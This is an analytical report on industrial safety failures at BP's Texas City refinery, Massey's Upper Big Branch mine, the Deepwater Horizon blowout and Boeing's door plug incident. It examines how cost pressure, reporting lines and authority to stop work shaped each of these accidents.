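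BP was more reserved about the causes. EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reports that the company's own report listed employees' failure to follow procedures as one of the critical factors in the explosion and said it had "greatly increased its consequences". BP also identified underlying faults in its systems, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006). When Merritt publicly blamed budget cuts before the federal investigation was complete, BP spokesman Ronnie Chappell replied that the company did not understand the basis for some of the board's comments. He still called BP's findings generally consistent with the board's, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*.

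### How far the cuts explain the accident

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board named inadequate resources among the root causes and said that budget cuts had impaired process safety. It also listed causes that had little to do with money, and some of these support BP's emphasis on local practice. Operators had let the liquid rise above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years. Supervisors knew that the gauge was faulty and still signed off the equipment checks. Managers put the trailers near the unit mainly because the spot was convenient for contractors, and moving them or cleaning a sight glass would have cost very little.

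Some of the refinery's problems also predated BP's ownership. OSHA had cited a similar blowdown drum there as unsafe in 1992, but withdrew the citation in a settlement with Amoco. In 1993 Amoco decided against a $400 million project that would have replaced all such drums, and in 1997 it replaced the worn-out drum on this unit with a similar one. The faulty gauge's settings came from data sheets that probably dated from 1975.

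According to BP's figures, the refinery's fixed costs fell by 52% between 1992 and 1999, and by 23% in the last of those years. If both figures were calculated in the same way, costs of $100 in 1992 had fallen to about $62 by 1998 under Amoco, and BP then cut them to $48. Amoco would therefore account for more than two-thirds of the reduction. Amoco had already cut costs heavily when BP made its cut, which is why one of BP's other refinery leaders considered a cut of the same percentage unsafe.

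The strongest evidence that BP's cuts contributed to the explosion concerns staffing and training. The 1999 target led directly to one operator doing the work of two, with less preparation for a startup that went wrong. A second operator might have noticed that liquid was entering the tower but not leaving, although the same false readings could have misled both. The missing flare mattered more to the outcome, and Amoco and BP share responsibility for it. The cut for 2005 explains little of the physical damage, because the refinery exploded less than three months into the year. It is better evidence that BP's London executives still put cutting costs first after three deaths.

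Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but this did not make the refinery safe. Much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, and the planned investment went mostly to docks, storage tanks and utilities. The process units, where the major accidents happened, received less attention. An executive who looked only at the total could reasonably have believed BP was dealing with the problem.

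Local practice and budget pressure are hard to separate. BP's investigation of the 2004 furnace fire found that inspectors had discovered the thinning pipe before the restart, and that schedule and budget pressure had discouraged anyone from delaying to repair it. BP's 2002 analysis had described refinery staff accepting cost cuts without challenge, even when the cuts made the plant less sound. Years of cuts can get people used to working around broken equipment, and they may keep doing so after the budget recovers.

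The cuts removed safeguards that might have stopped the tower from overflowing or made the overflow less deadly. BP could have afforded to keep those safeguards, since Texas City made a profit of more than $1 billion in 2004, the most of any refinery the company owned. Nobody can say whether the tower would have overflowed anyway, because no comparable refinery went through the same years without the cuts.

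## Production pressure at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine

Managers at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia reported output to company headquarters every half hour, whereas BP's cost targets reached Texas City through yearly budgets. Massey Energy, then the largest coal producer in Appalachia, owned the mine and ran it through a subsidiary, Performance Coal Company. An explosion there on 5 April 2010 killed 29 miners. It was the worst American coal mining disaster in 40 years. Don Blankenship, Massey's chairman and chief executive, had for years promoted a programme called S-1, P-2, meaning "safety first, production second".

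### The programme and its manual

Blankenship said in a 2008 deposition that he created the S-1 safety programme himself after watching Ford Motor Company's commercials about quality being "job one". *Upper Big Branch* (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011) examined how the programme worked in practice. It is the report of an independent panel that Davitt McAteer, a former head of the federal mine safety agency, led at the request of West Virginia's governor. Blankenship described the S-1 manual as a reference book of Massey's best safety practices, with rules on equipment and procedures that went beyond the law. Miners did not carry it at work, and he thought some mines might not have a copy.

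Six weeks after the explosion, Blankenship told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that he had introduced S-1 because other safety programmes were "too reliant on slogans and signs". He said Massey had never placed profits over safety and had more than 120 safety rules and equipment improvements that exceeded legal requirements. His examples included reflective clothing, reinforced boots, seat belts, strobe lights on underground vehicles, and steps instead of ladders on large trucks.

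Nearly all of these measures concern personal safety. They help stop a driver from falling or a vehicle from hitting a miner, but they do nothing about gas. McAteer and colleagues called several of them good practices but said they left out the basics of safe mining, such as ventilation and well-maintained equipment.

Massey also stopped checking whether its mines followed the manual. Blankenship testified that the company had once kept a list of S-1 compliant mines but no longer did. Frank Foster, a former safety director, testified that no mine was S-1 certified during his long tenure. The list was therefore either empty in those years or included uncertified mines.

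Gregory Clay, a purchasing agent who had worked at Upper Big Branch for 15 years, had never heard of an S-1 handbook and said the slogan "should be the other way around". Another employee, Bruce Vickers, said that whether safety came first depended on which boss you had. Zohar and Luria found a similar pattern in the 36 plants they studied.

### How the mine exploded

Coal seams contain methane, a flammable gas that escapes as miners cut into them. Page, Watkins and colleagues investigated the explosion at Upper Big Branch for the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) and reconstructed it in *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion*. The miners were working a longwall, a straight coal face about 1,000 feet long. A machine called a shearer cut along it with rotating drums while a row of hydraulic shields held up the roof.

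Methane probably seeped from cracks in the floor near one end of the face. Ventilation should have diluted it and carried it out of the mine. But Massey had installed only one of the two rows of extra roof supports that its own plan required in the tunnel there. Part of the roof had fallen and restricted the outgoing airflow, so gas collected.

The shearer was cutting sandstone as well as coal, and two of its bits had worn flat. Blunt bits rubbing against sandstone leave smears of metal hot enough to ignite methane. Water sprays on the shearer should have cooled the smears and pushed the gas away, but seven nozzles were missing and the water pressure was too low. The gas caught fire. The operator stopped the shearer just before 3 p.m., and the miners nearby began to leave. About two minutes later, the flame reached a larger pocket of methane, which exploded.

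That small first explosion became a disaster because it lifted and ignited fine coal dust, and the burning dust lifted and ignited more dust further on. Mines prevent this by spreading rock dust, usually powdered limestone, over the coal dust. When a blast lifts the mixture, the rock dust absorbs enough heat to stop the coal from burning. Federal rules required at least 65% of the dust to be incombustible in tunnels carrying fresh air in, and 80% in tunnels carrying used air out. Of the 1,803 samples investigators took after the explosion, 1,412 (78%) did not meet these requirements. The blast travelled through more than two miles of the mine and killed men about 5,000 feet from where it began.

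Page and colleagues concluded that nobody would have died if Massey had prevented any one of the three stages: the gas fire, the gas explosion or the dust explosion. Preventing each stage required only routine work, such as replacing bits and nozzles, supporting a roof or spreading limestone.

### The "run coal" memo and the Aracoma fire

*Industrial Homicide* (2011), the United Mine Workers of America's report on the disaster, quotes a memo Blankenship wrote in October 2005. In it, he told the recipients that if anyone asked them to do something other than run coal, such as building overcasts, they should "ignore them and run coal", because "coal pays the bills". An overcast is part of a mine's ventilation system, a permanent bridge that lets one current of air cross another without mixing.

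A week later he sent a second memo to the superintendents of Massey's underground mines. According to the text on Daily Kos, he wrote that "safety and S-1 is our first responsibility" and productivity second. Fernholz, in *The American Prospect*, guessed that lawyers had prompted the memo. A news report reposted in *Economic Calendar* (2008) quotes a further passage, which told superintendents to make every effort to do necessary safety jobs, but without taking people or equipment from the sections producing coal. Superintendents therefore still had to do safety work with only the labour that production did not need.

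Blankenship later explained that the first memo was about construction for future use, at a time when Massey was struggling to fill its orders. That may be true, but a company that is behind on its orders is under pressure to put production ahead of safety.

In January 2006, three months after the memos, a fire broke out at Massey's Aracoma Alma No. 1 mine. A misaligned conveyor belt had ignited combustible material that had piled up beside it. Somebody had removed ventilation walls, so smoke poured into the escape route. Ten of the twelve men in one crew felt their way out, but Don Bragg and Ellery Hatfield died. The Massey subsidiary that ran the mine pleaded guilty to ten criminal charges. Fines and civil penalties came to $4.2 million, the most any coal company had paid under federal mine safety law at the time.

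At the widows' trial in 2008, their lawyer showed jurors the production memos and said the men "died over money", Claims Journal reported. The case ended in a settlement. When a questioner accused Blankenship of indifference to his miners' safety, he answered that "it is just the opposite", according to Fortune (2014).

Six days before the Aracoma fire, Linton Stump, one of Blankenship's troubleshooters, wrote to him about the mine's conveyor belts. Stump warned that managers were writing in their safety reports that everything was okay when "indeed it was not". The warning left little time to prevent the fire, but it gave Blankenship reason to know, four years before Upper Big Branch, that reassuring reports from a Massey mine could be false.

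Upper Big Branch used many airlock doors instead of overcasts. Doors are cheaper and quicker to install, but they leak, and leaving them open diverts air from its intended route. Massey later conceded that some of the doors departed from its own best practices (Schmidt, *Massey takes on MSHA shortcomings in UBB letter*). No evidence ties the doors directly to the 2005 memo, but they are what one would expect from managers who took it seriously.

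### What managers counted

Foremen at Upper Big Branch filled in reports at the start, middle and end of each shift, recording in seconds how long it took to load a shuttle car, haul the coal away and bolt a row of roof. McAteer and colleagues found that every boss seemed to know the "Six Key Numbers" that interested senior managers. Four were rates for loading coal, hauling it, dumping it at the feeder and bolting the roof. The other two were the average depth of a cut and the distance each mining machine advanced. The forms had no entry for how much rock dust a crew had spread or how much coal dust it had cleared.

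Managers also wanted to know when and why coal was not moving. Yet foremen who stopped work because of a danger, such as very poor ventilation, had instructions to write only "downtime". The production record therefore omitted potentially deadly conditions and did not distinguish a foreman who had stopped to fix the air from one whose crew was slow.

Some managers knew more than these forms suggest. Page and colleagues found that the mine kept two sets of books. Inspectors and miners could read the official examination book, which by law had to list every hazard. Internal production and maintenance books listed hazards that the official book left out, including the practice of removing water sprays from the shearer. Mine managers therefore recorded hazards and kept that information from the people in danger, whereas at Texas City bad news was lost as managers summarised it for their superiors.

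Jonah Bowles, a safety director at another Massey operation who mentored the two safety directors at Upper Big Branch, wrote the estimated cost on each citation for a safety violation and sometimes phoned the superintendent with that day's cost. This could have made superintendents more careful, but when safety directors met each month, they usually discussed the number of violations rather than what was wrong, and Bowles didn't know whether anyone told the miners exposed to the hazards about them.

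### What happened to people who stopped work

Brian Collins, a foreman, found too little air in his section before a shift and kept his crew from mining for about an hour while they fixed the airflow. The next day, he said, a vice-president of Performance Coal suspended him for three days for "poor work performance".

Dean Jones, who ran another section and died in the explosion, had told his wife almost daily that he had no air. She said that when he once shut the section down, Performance Coal's president, Chris Blanchard, had the dispatcher tell him to restart it within minutes or lose his job. The family needed his health insurance because their son had cystic fibrosis. Another foreman independently described hearing the mine superintendent pass on a threat from Blanchard to "get rid of every one" of Jones's crew.

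These threats came from the subsidiary's managers, though one employee testified that Blankenship had pressed managers to restart production immediately. Some foremen resisted, and told investigators they were going to run coal properly and didn't care if Massey fired them for it.

That attitude was financially risky for many miners. Massey offered three-year "enhanced employment agreements" with higher pay, bonuses and guaranteed work. A miner who left early, or whom Massey dismissed for poor performance, misconduct or a serious safety infraction, had to repay all the extra money and could not work at a competitor's coal mine within 90 miles. A miner who received an extra $10,000 and took home $7,000 of it after tax, for example, would still owe Massey the full $10,000. Managers decided what counted as poor performance, and Collins had lost three days' work on that charge.

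MSHA ran a hotline for anonymous complaints, but it received none about underground conditions at Upper Big Branch in nearly four years. Massey had its own safety line, which some miners said they avoided for fear of retaliation.

### Two men to dust a whole mine

Spreading rock dust was a part-time job for two men. Supervisors often sent them to do other work, and their main machine kept breaking down. Nathaniel Jeter, who had the job until February 2010, said he told Blanchard about the problem in 2008 and that Blanchard replied he hadn't known the mine had such a machine. Jeter had a reason to criticise Massey, which had fired him for allegedly sleeping at work, a charge he denied. But the notebook his successors kept supports his complaint. It records broken equipment, days with no motor to pull the duster and days with no helper, and an entry from two weeks before the explosion reads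 "I'm set up to fail here."

The mine's own inspection records support this. Between 10 March and 4 April, examiners noted 561 times that conveyor belts needed dusting, but the records show only 65 dustings, or 12% of the requests. McAteer and colleagues caution that some of the handwriting was hard to read, though such errors could hardly explain so large a gap.

Rock dust was cheap, at about $28 a ton in 2010, but the mine lacked workers to spread it and a machine that worked. Managers also did not know how far short the dusting fell. Lawyers for Performance Coal told MSHA that the company had never had its dust analysed independently. Foremen judged it by colour or waited for an inspector to issue a citation.

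### The injury record

Blankenship told the Senate subcommittee that Massey had cut its rate of lost-time accidents by 90% and had beaten the industry average in 17 of the previous 19 years. Page and colleagues audited Upper Big Branch's records, and their findings differed from his account. The rates below are annual injuries per 100 full-time workers, counting only injuries that kept a worker off the job for at least a day.

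| Injury rate | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the mine | 5.55 | 2.41 | 6.07 | 5.81 |
| After MSHA's audit | 5.55 | 2.89 | 11.50 | 10.24 |
| National average, underground coal mines | 4.79 | 4.74 | 4.26 | 4.04 |

Even the rates the mine reported were worse than average in three of the four years. In 2009, it reported 14 such injuries and left out 11 more, according to the United Mine Workers of America. A board outside the miners' bathhouse listed reportable injuries, with room for the injured worker's name. McAteer and colleagues suspected that this discouraged people from reporting injuries.

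Massey acknowledged errors in September 2010. Schmidt reports that it revised its 2009 injury rate from 1.67 to 2.33, a 40% increase, and said this was still better than the industry average. These figures are far below the mine's own, so they appear to cover the whole company. Massey also ran surface mines and processing plants, so a good company average could easily hide one dangerous underground mine. The three federal safety awards that Blankenship cited to the Senate went to two processing plants and a surface mine.

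Deaths are harder to leave out of the records. Journalists at American University, whose study McAteer and colleagues cite, counted 54 deaths in Massey's mines from 2000 to 2010, the worst record of any American coal company. Twenty-three of the deaths came before the explosion, a number Blankenship called "about average" for a large producer. Peabody Energy, a larger company, had six in the same period. Massey mined 17.5 million tons of coal for each death and Peabody 296 million. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in safety, because Peabody got much of its coal from big surface mines, where fewer workers produce each ton.

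### Where the investigators agreed and differed

McAteer's panel, MSHA and the union agreed that the shearer had ignited methane, that coal dust had spread the explosion and that Massey could have prevented it. Their findings were not fully independent, because all three took part in the same underground investigation and the panel sat in on most of MSHA's interviews. The union could not attend the interviews and received few transcripts. Eighteen company officials, including Blankenship, Blanchard and Massey's vice-president for safety, exercised their right not to testify, so evidence about what senior managers intended comes mostly from subordinates and documents.

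Investigators explained Massey's conduct in different ways. McAteer and colleagues relied on Vaughan's idea of normalisation of deviance, arguing that miners and managers had worked with bad air and broken equipment for so long that these seemed ordinary. Page and colleagues put more weight on intent, describing "systematic, intentional, and aggressive efforts" to avoid safety rules. The union called the deaths an "industrial homicide", though it acknowledged that this is not a specific crime.

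Normalisation explains the crews' conduct better than the managers', which fits intent more closely. A crew that looks for air at the start of each shift may well have stopped finding this odd. But a manager who leaves a hazard out of the official book and records it in a private one still recognises it as a hazard. McAteer and colleagues concluded that Massey had frequently and knowingly broken the law, so normalisation cannot be the whole explanation. Federal prosecutors later charged Blankenship in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia with conspiring to violate mine safety standards.

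The panel and the union also faulted MSHA and the state's mine safety office for failing to use all their powers. The union said MSHA had approved a flawed ventilation plan that relied on 33 sets of airlock doors. MSHA left its own performance to a separate internal review.

### Massey's defence

Massey called the explosion a natural disaster in its final report, which appeared in June 2011, two days after Alpha Natural Resources took over the company. Alpha said it had neither authorised nor reviewed the report. According to NPR's *In Final Report, Coal Mine Company Calls Deadly Blast 'A Natural Disaster'* (2011), Massey's experts concluded that a sudden rush of natural gas had entered the mine. They denied that coal dust, poor ventilation or a badly maintained shearer had contributed.

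This theory had some basis. Gas had burst from the mine's floor in 2003 and 2004, and investigators had found a long crack in the floor beneath the shearer. MSHA agreed that the methane probably came from the floor, but the union said the crack soon closed into solid rock and showed no sign of gas. Massey and MSHA mainly disagreed about how much gas there was. Page and colleagues calculated that a flame that extensive, fed by methane alone, would have raised the pressure above about 120 pounds per square inch throughout the affected area, and the damage showed that it had not. The earlier outbursts had been small and faded within days. Those outbursts also weaken the claim that nobody could have prepared for gas. MSHA had recommended precautions after them, but NPR found no evidence that either Massey or the agency had followed up.

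According to International Coal News, Massey's general counsel, Shane Harvey, argued that the explosion had spoiled the dust samples, since samples from areas it had not reached looked good. MSHA's figures partly support him. In the affected area, 90.5% of 1,353 samples failed. The failure rate elsewhere was much lower but still high, at roughly 190 of 450 samples, or 42%. The explosion also cannot explain the dusting crew's notebook or the 561 requests, which predate it.

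Massey Energy (2010) complained that MSHA had "effectively ordered us to change our ventilation plan". According to Massey, MSHA had pressed it since 2009 to replace a design that had worked for 14 years with one that sent less air to the longwall and forced dirty air from other sections to take a roundabout route out. McAteer and colleagues also found that sections of the mine competed for air, and that when the longwall had enough, Jones's section had very little.

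MSHA said it had rejected Massey's ventilation proposals because they omitted basic information such as the amount and direction of the air. Mine engineers testified that they didn't know who was in charge of ventilation. Massey also weakened its complaint about MSHA's ventilation changes by maintaining in its final report that the mine had far more fresh air than the law required. If so, the changes could not have done much harm. Massey also ran a shearer with worn bits and missing sprays, which no ventilation plan required it to do.

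Massey fairly pointed out that MSHA had a conflict of interest in investigating an accident its own decisions might have helped cause. The union also objected to the closed interviews. McAteer's panel had less reason to protect the agency. It criticised MSHA severely but held Massey's management ultimately responsible.

Blankenship also argued that Massey had already been correcting its problems. He testified that a "hazard elimination committee" of top managers had cut the most serious violations at Upper Big Branch by about 80% after October 2009. But in *Hazard Elimination*, an internal memo written three months before the explosion, Ross (2010) complained that supervisors showed "no signs of accepting" the programme and asked when Massey was going to get serious.

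McAteer and colleagues responded to the complaint about ventilation that Massey could have stopped production if it thought the government's plan was unsafe. Blankenship had told the Senate that Massey once did so for two days before giving in. Massey's managers were therefore willing to halt the mine over a ventilation dispute with a regulator, though one of them had suspended Collins for halting a single section for an hour.

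## Who could stop the work at Deepwater Horizon and Boeing

Brian Collins, the foreman at Upper Big Branch who kept his crew from mining for an hour, could act because he had noticed the danger and was in charge of the section. Larger operations often split knowledge and authority between different people. In April 2010, BP's engineers on shore knew that the cement job at the bottom of the Macondo oil well was difficult and might fail. The men on the rig, who could have closed the well, mostly did not know this. At Boeing, senior managers knew that factory workers struggled with the procedure for removing parts, and they were still working on the problem when a panel blew out of a new aircraft in January 2024.

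### Tony Hayward's promise

After the Baker panel reported on BP's refineries in January 2007, the trade magazine ISHN quoted John Browne as telling reporters, "BP gets it. And I get it, too." He left that May over an unrelated personal scandal. His successor, Tony Hayward, who had run BP's exploration and production business, promised to focus "like a laser" on safe and reliable operations.

Hayward followed this with some action. BP began to replace its sites' separate rules with a single operating management system, which set common standards for controlling risk. He also cut thousands of jobs to make the company simpler and cheaper to run. In October 2009, OSHA proposed fines of $87 million at Texas City, mostly because BP had not fixed hazards as it had agreed to after the 2005 explosion. BP disputed this but paid $50.6 million in 2010 to settle part of the case.

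Two months after the Macondo blowout, Hayward told a congressional committee that he had taken no part in the decisions about the well. The committee had already written to him about those decisions. According to the campaign group Oil Change International, the committee wrote that BP appeared to have made several of them for economic reasons, and that a BP drilling engineer had called Macondo a "nightmare well" five days before the disaster.

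The head of a global oil company does not normally choose the cement for one well, but he is responsible for the arrangements under which other people choose it. Investigators wrote little about Hayward's part in those arrangements. A commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center points out that the presidential commission on the spill stressed safety management "from the highest levels on down" but did not analyse those levels. The evidence about Macondo is therefore more useful for judging the mechanisms BP had in place than for judging whether Hayward meant his promise.

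### Nine decisions that raised the risk

BP operated the Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana. Transocean supplied the Deepwater Horizon rig and its crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement. By 20 April 2010, the well was almost six weeks late and more than $58 million over budget, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011).

The crew had finished drilling and was closing the well so that another rig could produce oil from it later. Three things could hold back the oil and gas: cement at the bottom, the weight of the drilling mud above it, and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. BP planned to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater while the blowout preventer was open, which would leave the cement as the only physical barrier.

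The National Commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk of a blowout, each of which had a less risky alternative. The list refers to centralisers, which hold the well's steel casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it, and to a cement evaluation log, which measures the quality of the cement from inside the well. It also refers to spacer, a fluid that keeps mud and seawater apart, and to pits, the tanks in which a crew measures how much fluid enters and leaves the well.

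| Decision | Saved time? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more centralisers of the preferred design | Yes | BP on shore |
| Not waiting for cement stability tests, or not redesigning the cement | Yes | Halliburton, perhaps with BP, on shore |
| Not running a cement evaluation log | Yes | BP on shore |
| Making spacer from leftover materials to avoid disposal problems | Yes | BP on shore |
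| Removing mud before setting the upper cement plug | Unclear | BP on shore |
| Setting that plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, in seawater | Unclear | BP on shore, with the regulator's approval |
| Installing no extra barriers | Yes | BP on shore |
| Not investigating a troubling pressure test further | Yes | BP, perhaps with Transocean, on the rig |
| Bypassing the pits and doing other jobs while replacing the mud | Yes | Transocean, perhaps with BP, on the rig |

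Seven of the nine decisions on the commission's list saved time, and BP's staff on shore made six of the nine on their own. The list covers only decisions that raised the risk, so it cannot show how often the same people chose the slower option. The commission also said it could not tell whether anyone had consciously chosen a riskier method to save money.

The dispute over centralisers shows how such a choice could go ahead without being stopped. BP had six of the design it preferred, fewer than Halliburton recommended. Gregory Walz, who led the engineers, had 15 more flown to the rig. John Guide, who ran operations at the well, objected that these could catch on other equipment and would take ten hours to fit. Walz gave way. Another engineer, Brett Cocales, disagreed with a colleague who thought the extra ones unnecessary, but ended his email "who cares, it's done, end of story, [we] will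 probably be fine".

BP did not tell Halliburton how many centralisers it had used. One of Halliburton's engineers found out by overhearing a conversation on the rig. BP later said that the 15 it left out may have been the right type after all. The commission could not establish that leaving them out caused the blowout, but it concluded that BP's team had examined only the risk of getting equipment stuck.

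At Deepwater Horizon, nobody independent of the schedule had to approve changes to the drilling procedures. BP required a serious peer review of a well's initial design and a formal process for later design changes, but it typically required neither for changes to drilling procedures in the last weeks and days, when a well behind schedule puts the most pressure on its team.

The plan for closing Macondo changed repeatedly. On 12 April, the team intended to set the upper cement plug less than 1,000 feet below the seabed. Two days later, it intended to set the plug before replacing the mud above the seabed with seawater. By 20 April, it intended to replace 3,300 feet of mud below the seabed as well, and to set the plug only afterwards. Merrick Kelley, who was responsible at BP for the equipment that supposedly required such a deep plug, told the commission he had recommended setting it about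 1,300 feet below the seabed. The team could ignore that advice because he had no power to delay the plan.

The federal regulator did have the power to stop the work. Its rules allowed a plug no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed unless the alternative was at least as safe. BP asked for an exception on 16 April, and an official, after speaking with BP, approved it in less than 90 minutes.

### What the crew did not know

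On 20 April, the crew tested the cement by lowering the pressure in the well and checking whether it rose again. The pressure rose repeatedly, which meant that oil and gas were leaking in. BP's supervisors and the Transocean crew assumed from the start that the well could not be leaking. They ran more tests and discussed other explanations until they convinced themselves that the cement was sound.

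Many people at BP and Halliburton knew that the cement job had been difficult, but they told the rig crew little about it. Two Halliburton tests in February and one in April had indicated that the cement mixture was unstable, and Halliburton seems not to have reported some of these results to BP. *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (National Academies, 2012) adds that nobody acted on evidence, available before the blowout, that valves near the bottom of the casing had probably failed to seal. One of BP's two supervisors on the rig, Bob Kaluza, was on his first stint there. BP had no procedure for interpreting the pressure test and no enforced rule that staff must phone the shore about confusing results, and it appears that nobody phoned.

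More signs followed that evening. Just after 9 p.m., the crew turned off the pumps for six minutes. The pressure in the drill pipe should have held steady or fallen, but it rose by about 250 pounds per square inch, and nobody appears to have noticed. At about 9.30 p.m., the driller and a supervisor noticed an odd difference in pressure between two pipes. A colleague saw them discussing it calmly, but they did not close the well. When mud began spewing onto the rig floor between 9.40 and 9.43, the men acted immediately, but gas had already passed the blowout preventer. The first explosion came at about 9.49, and eleven men died.

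The Interior Department's investigation listed the lack of an effective "stop work" policy as a contributing cause, according to the Belfer Center. A better policy might have helped during the pressure test, when a crew member with doubts would have had to contradict several supervisors. It would have made less difference at 9.30, because the men at the controls could already close the well but needed a reason to think it was leaking. Their colleagues on shore had several reasons to think so.

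In December 2009, gas entered a well under a Transocean rig in the North Sea while the crew was replacing mud with seawater. A test like the one later run on the Deepwater Horizon had supposedly shown that the barrier was sound. The crew closed the well in time. Transocean prepared a presentation warning that "tested barriers can fail", and six days before the Deepwater Horizon explosion it sent a milder notice to its North Sea rigs. By its own account, neither reached the Deepwater Horizon. Transocean argued that the two incidents were too different for this to matter, but the National Commission called the differences largely cosmetic.

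### Hopkins on reporting lines

The commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, published a longer investigation in 2011. A statement about it in beSpacific's *Chief Counsel's Report* attributed the disaster ultimately to management failures rather than mechanical ones. In his 2012 book *Disastrous Decisions*, Andrew Hopkins looks for the cause of those failures in BP's structure.

BP was divided into business units whose leaders answered for their commercial results. Each unit's engineers worked for those leaders, who assessed them and influenced their careers. An engineer who insisted on a costly delay was therefore asking his own boss to miss a target. Hopkins argues that engineers in this position will give way too often, even if they are conscientious and nobody orders them to. He recommends that they report to more senior engineers, in a line that runs up to head office. If an engineer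 and a business manager cannot agree, the dispute then goes up both lines until it reaches someone in charge of both. A delay to one well matters less to that person the more senior they are.

Shortly before the blowout, BP separated the drilling engineers in the Gulf of Mexico from the operations staff, so Walz did not work for Guide. But both groups ultimately reported to the vice-president in charge of drilling in the Gulf, who was responsible for getting wells finished. Walz could have raised the issue of the centralisers with his superiors, but he had little reason to expect them to back a ten-hour delay.

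Bob Dudley, who replaced Hayward in October 2010, created a central organisation called Safety and Operational Risk. Its head, Mark Bly, reported directly to Dudley and had led BP's own investigation of the blowout. The organisation placed specialists in the business units, where they could see the work. They answered to Bly instead of the local manager and had authority to intervene in BP's technical activities. At Macondo, such a specialist could have demanded a review of the new plan for the cement plug without risking a poor appraisal from the people waiting for the well to be finished.

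Hopkins's argument rests on comparing a few companies and accidents, and it cannot be tested by experiment. BP has had no blowout on the scale of Macondo since, but such events are so rare that this proves little, and a fire at its refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers in 2022. The remedy also applies only within a company. A central safety organisation at BP would not have passed Transocean's North Sea warning to the rig, and it could have acted on Halliburton's cement tests only if it had seen them.

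### What Boeing's employees told the expert panel

In 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Boeing made a change like the one Hopkins recommends. The board moved all engineers under the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. It also set up a safety committee of directors, and the company launched an online reporting channel called Speak Up. In 2020, Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety management. The experts, whom the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) selected, began in March 2023 and reported in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

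The review mattered to the question of who had authority to stop work because the FAA delegates much of its oversight to more than 1,000 Boeing employees, who approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on its behalf. In that role, they are legally separate from Boeing and can refuse approval, but Boeing still pays them.

The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and two of its unions, and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. The Boeing interviews covered six sites and every level from line workers to a member of the board. The panel asked Boeing for evidence that it put safety above all other priorities, and found none that matched the commitment the company described. It reported "a disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture. Many employees did not know what Boeing's safety programmes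 were for, and some doubted that they would last.

Boeing had several reporting systems, and employees did not understand when to use each one. They distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. This could work well with a good manager, but the panel could not verify that anyone recorded these reports or followed up on them. Employees who did file a report did not always learn the outcome.

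Managers could end up investigating safety reports from employees whose pay and promotion they decided, and some employees hesitated to report for fear of retaliation. The employees acting for the FAA had more protection because Boeing had separated their management from the design engineers in 2021. The FAA panel considered this an improvement but found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the ranking of staff for furloughs. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. In some cases, FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled the employees acting for the FAA and the agency's oversight staff without consulting them.

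Boeing's experience is a reason to be wary of reforms that consist of new reporting lines. Boeing had changed its organisation chart, but its written procedures still described the old one. When the panel asked for figures showing whether the changes were working, Boeing supplied none. Its measures of safety training counted course completions and did not test what people had learned.

The panel found that some employees feared retaliation and that Boeing's structure gave them grounds for it, but its methods were mainly qualitative and it did not report what share of employees had this fear. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

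### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a month before the panel finished, an Alaska Airlines 737 climbing through about 14,800 feet lost a door plug, the piece that fills an unused exit. Eight people had minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the four bolts that should have held the plug down were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

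Workers at the factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the door plug in September 2023 so that others could repair some rivets. Boeing's rules required them to create a removal record, which would have triggered an inspection once the plug was back in place, but nobody did. The quality inspectors could have held the aircraft, but without that record they had no notice that the plug needed inspection. No one experienced with door plugs was on duty when workers opened and closed it, and none of the staff said they knew who had opened it.

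Boeing's procedure for removing parts was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases in which it applied. The company had revised it 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023, the procedure was involved in 16 compliance problems that Boeing disclosed to the FAA or the FAA raised with Boeing. Employees also filed 35 Speak Up reports about it between January 2019 and April 2024, a period that includes the first months after the accident.

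These warnings had reached Boeing's senior leaders, who knew about problems with both the procedure and the training of new workers. In June 2023 the company began a formal risk assessment of part removals, which was still going on when the plug came off. Meanwhile, Boeing kept building aircraft under the same procedure with a less experienced workforce. The manager of the 737 programme estimated that 25% to 30% of employees had more than ten years' experience, down from about 50% a decade earlier. Boeing also had no rule for when a known weakness was serious enough to slow production, so better reporting channels alone would not have prevented this accident.

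The NTSB's evidence on fear and pressure is more mixed than the panel's. Most of the production workers it interviewed felt comfortable taking concerns to their managers, and most who mentioned pressure to meet deadlines did not think it excessive. A few, including one manager, feared reprisals. The NTSB knew it had interviewed too few people to judge by and planned a survey of Boeing's workforce for October 2024. A strike stopped production for seven weeks, and the NTSB decided that a later survey would not reflect conditions in 2023. It therefore concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture, and asked the FAA to convene an independent panel to do so.

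### Boeing's reforms in 2026

After the accident, the FAA increased its oversight at Renton and temporarily capped 737 production at 38 aircraft a month, according to WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols*. Boeing held meetings where production workers could raise concerns, and agreed with the FAA on six measures to monitor, including employee proficiency and the amount of unfinished work on aircraft leaving the factory. Funk (2025), in *NTSB Chair says systemic failures led to door plug flying off Boeing*, reported that by June 2025 NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy thought Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had improved safety but needed to do more.

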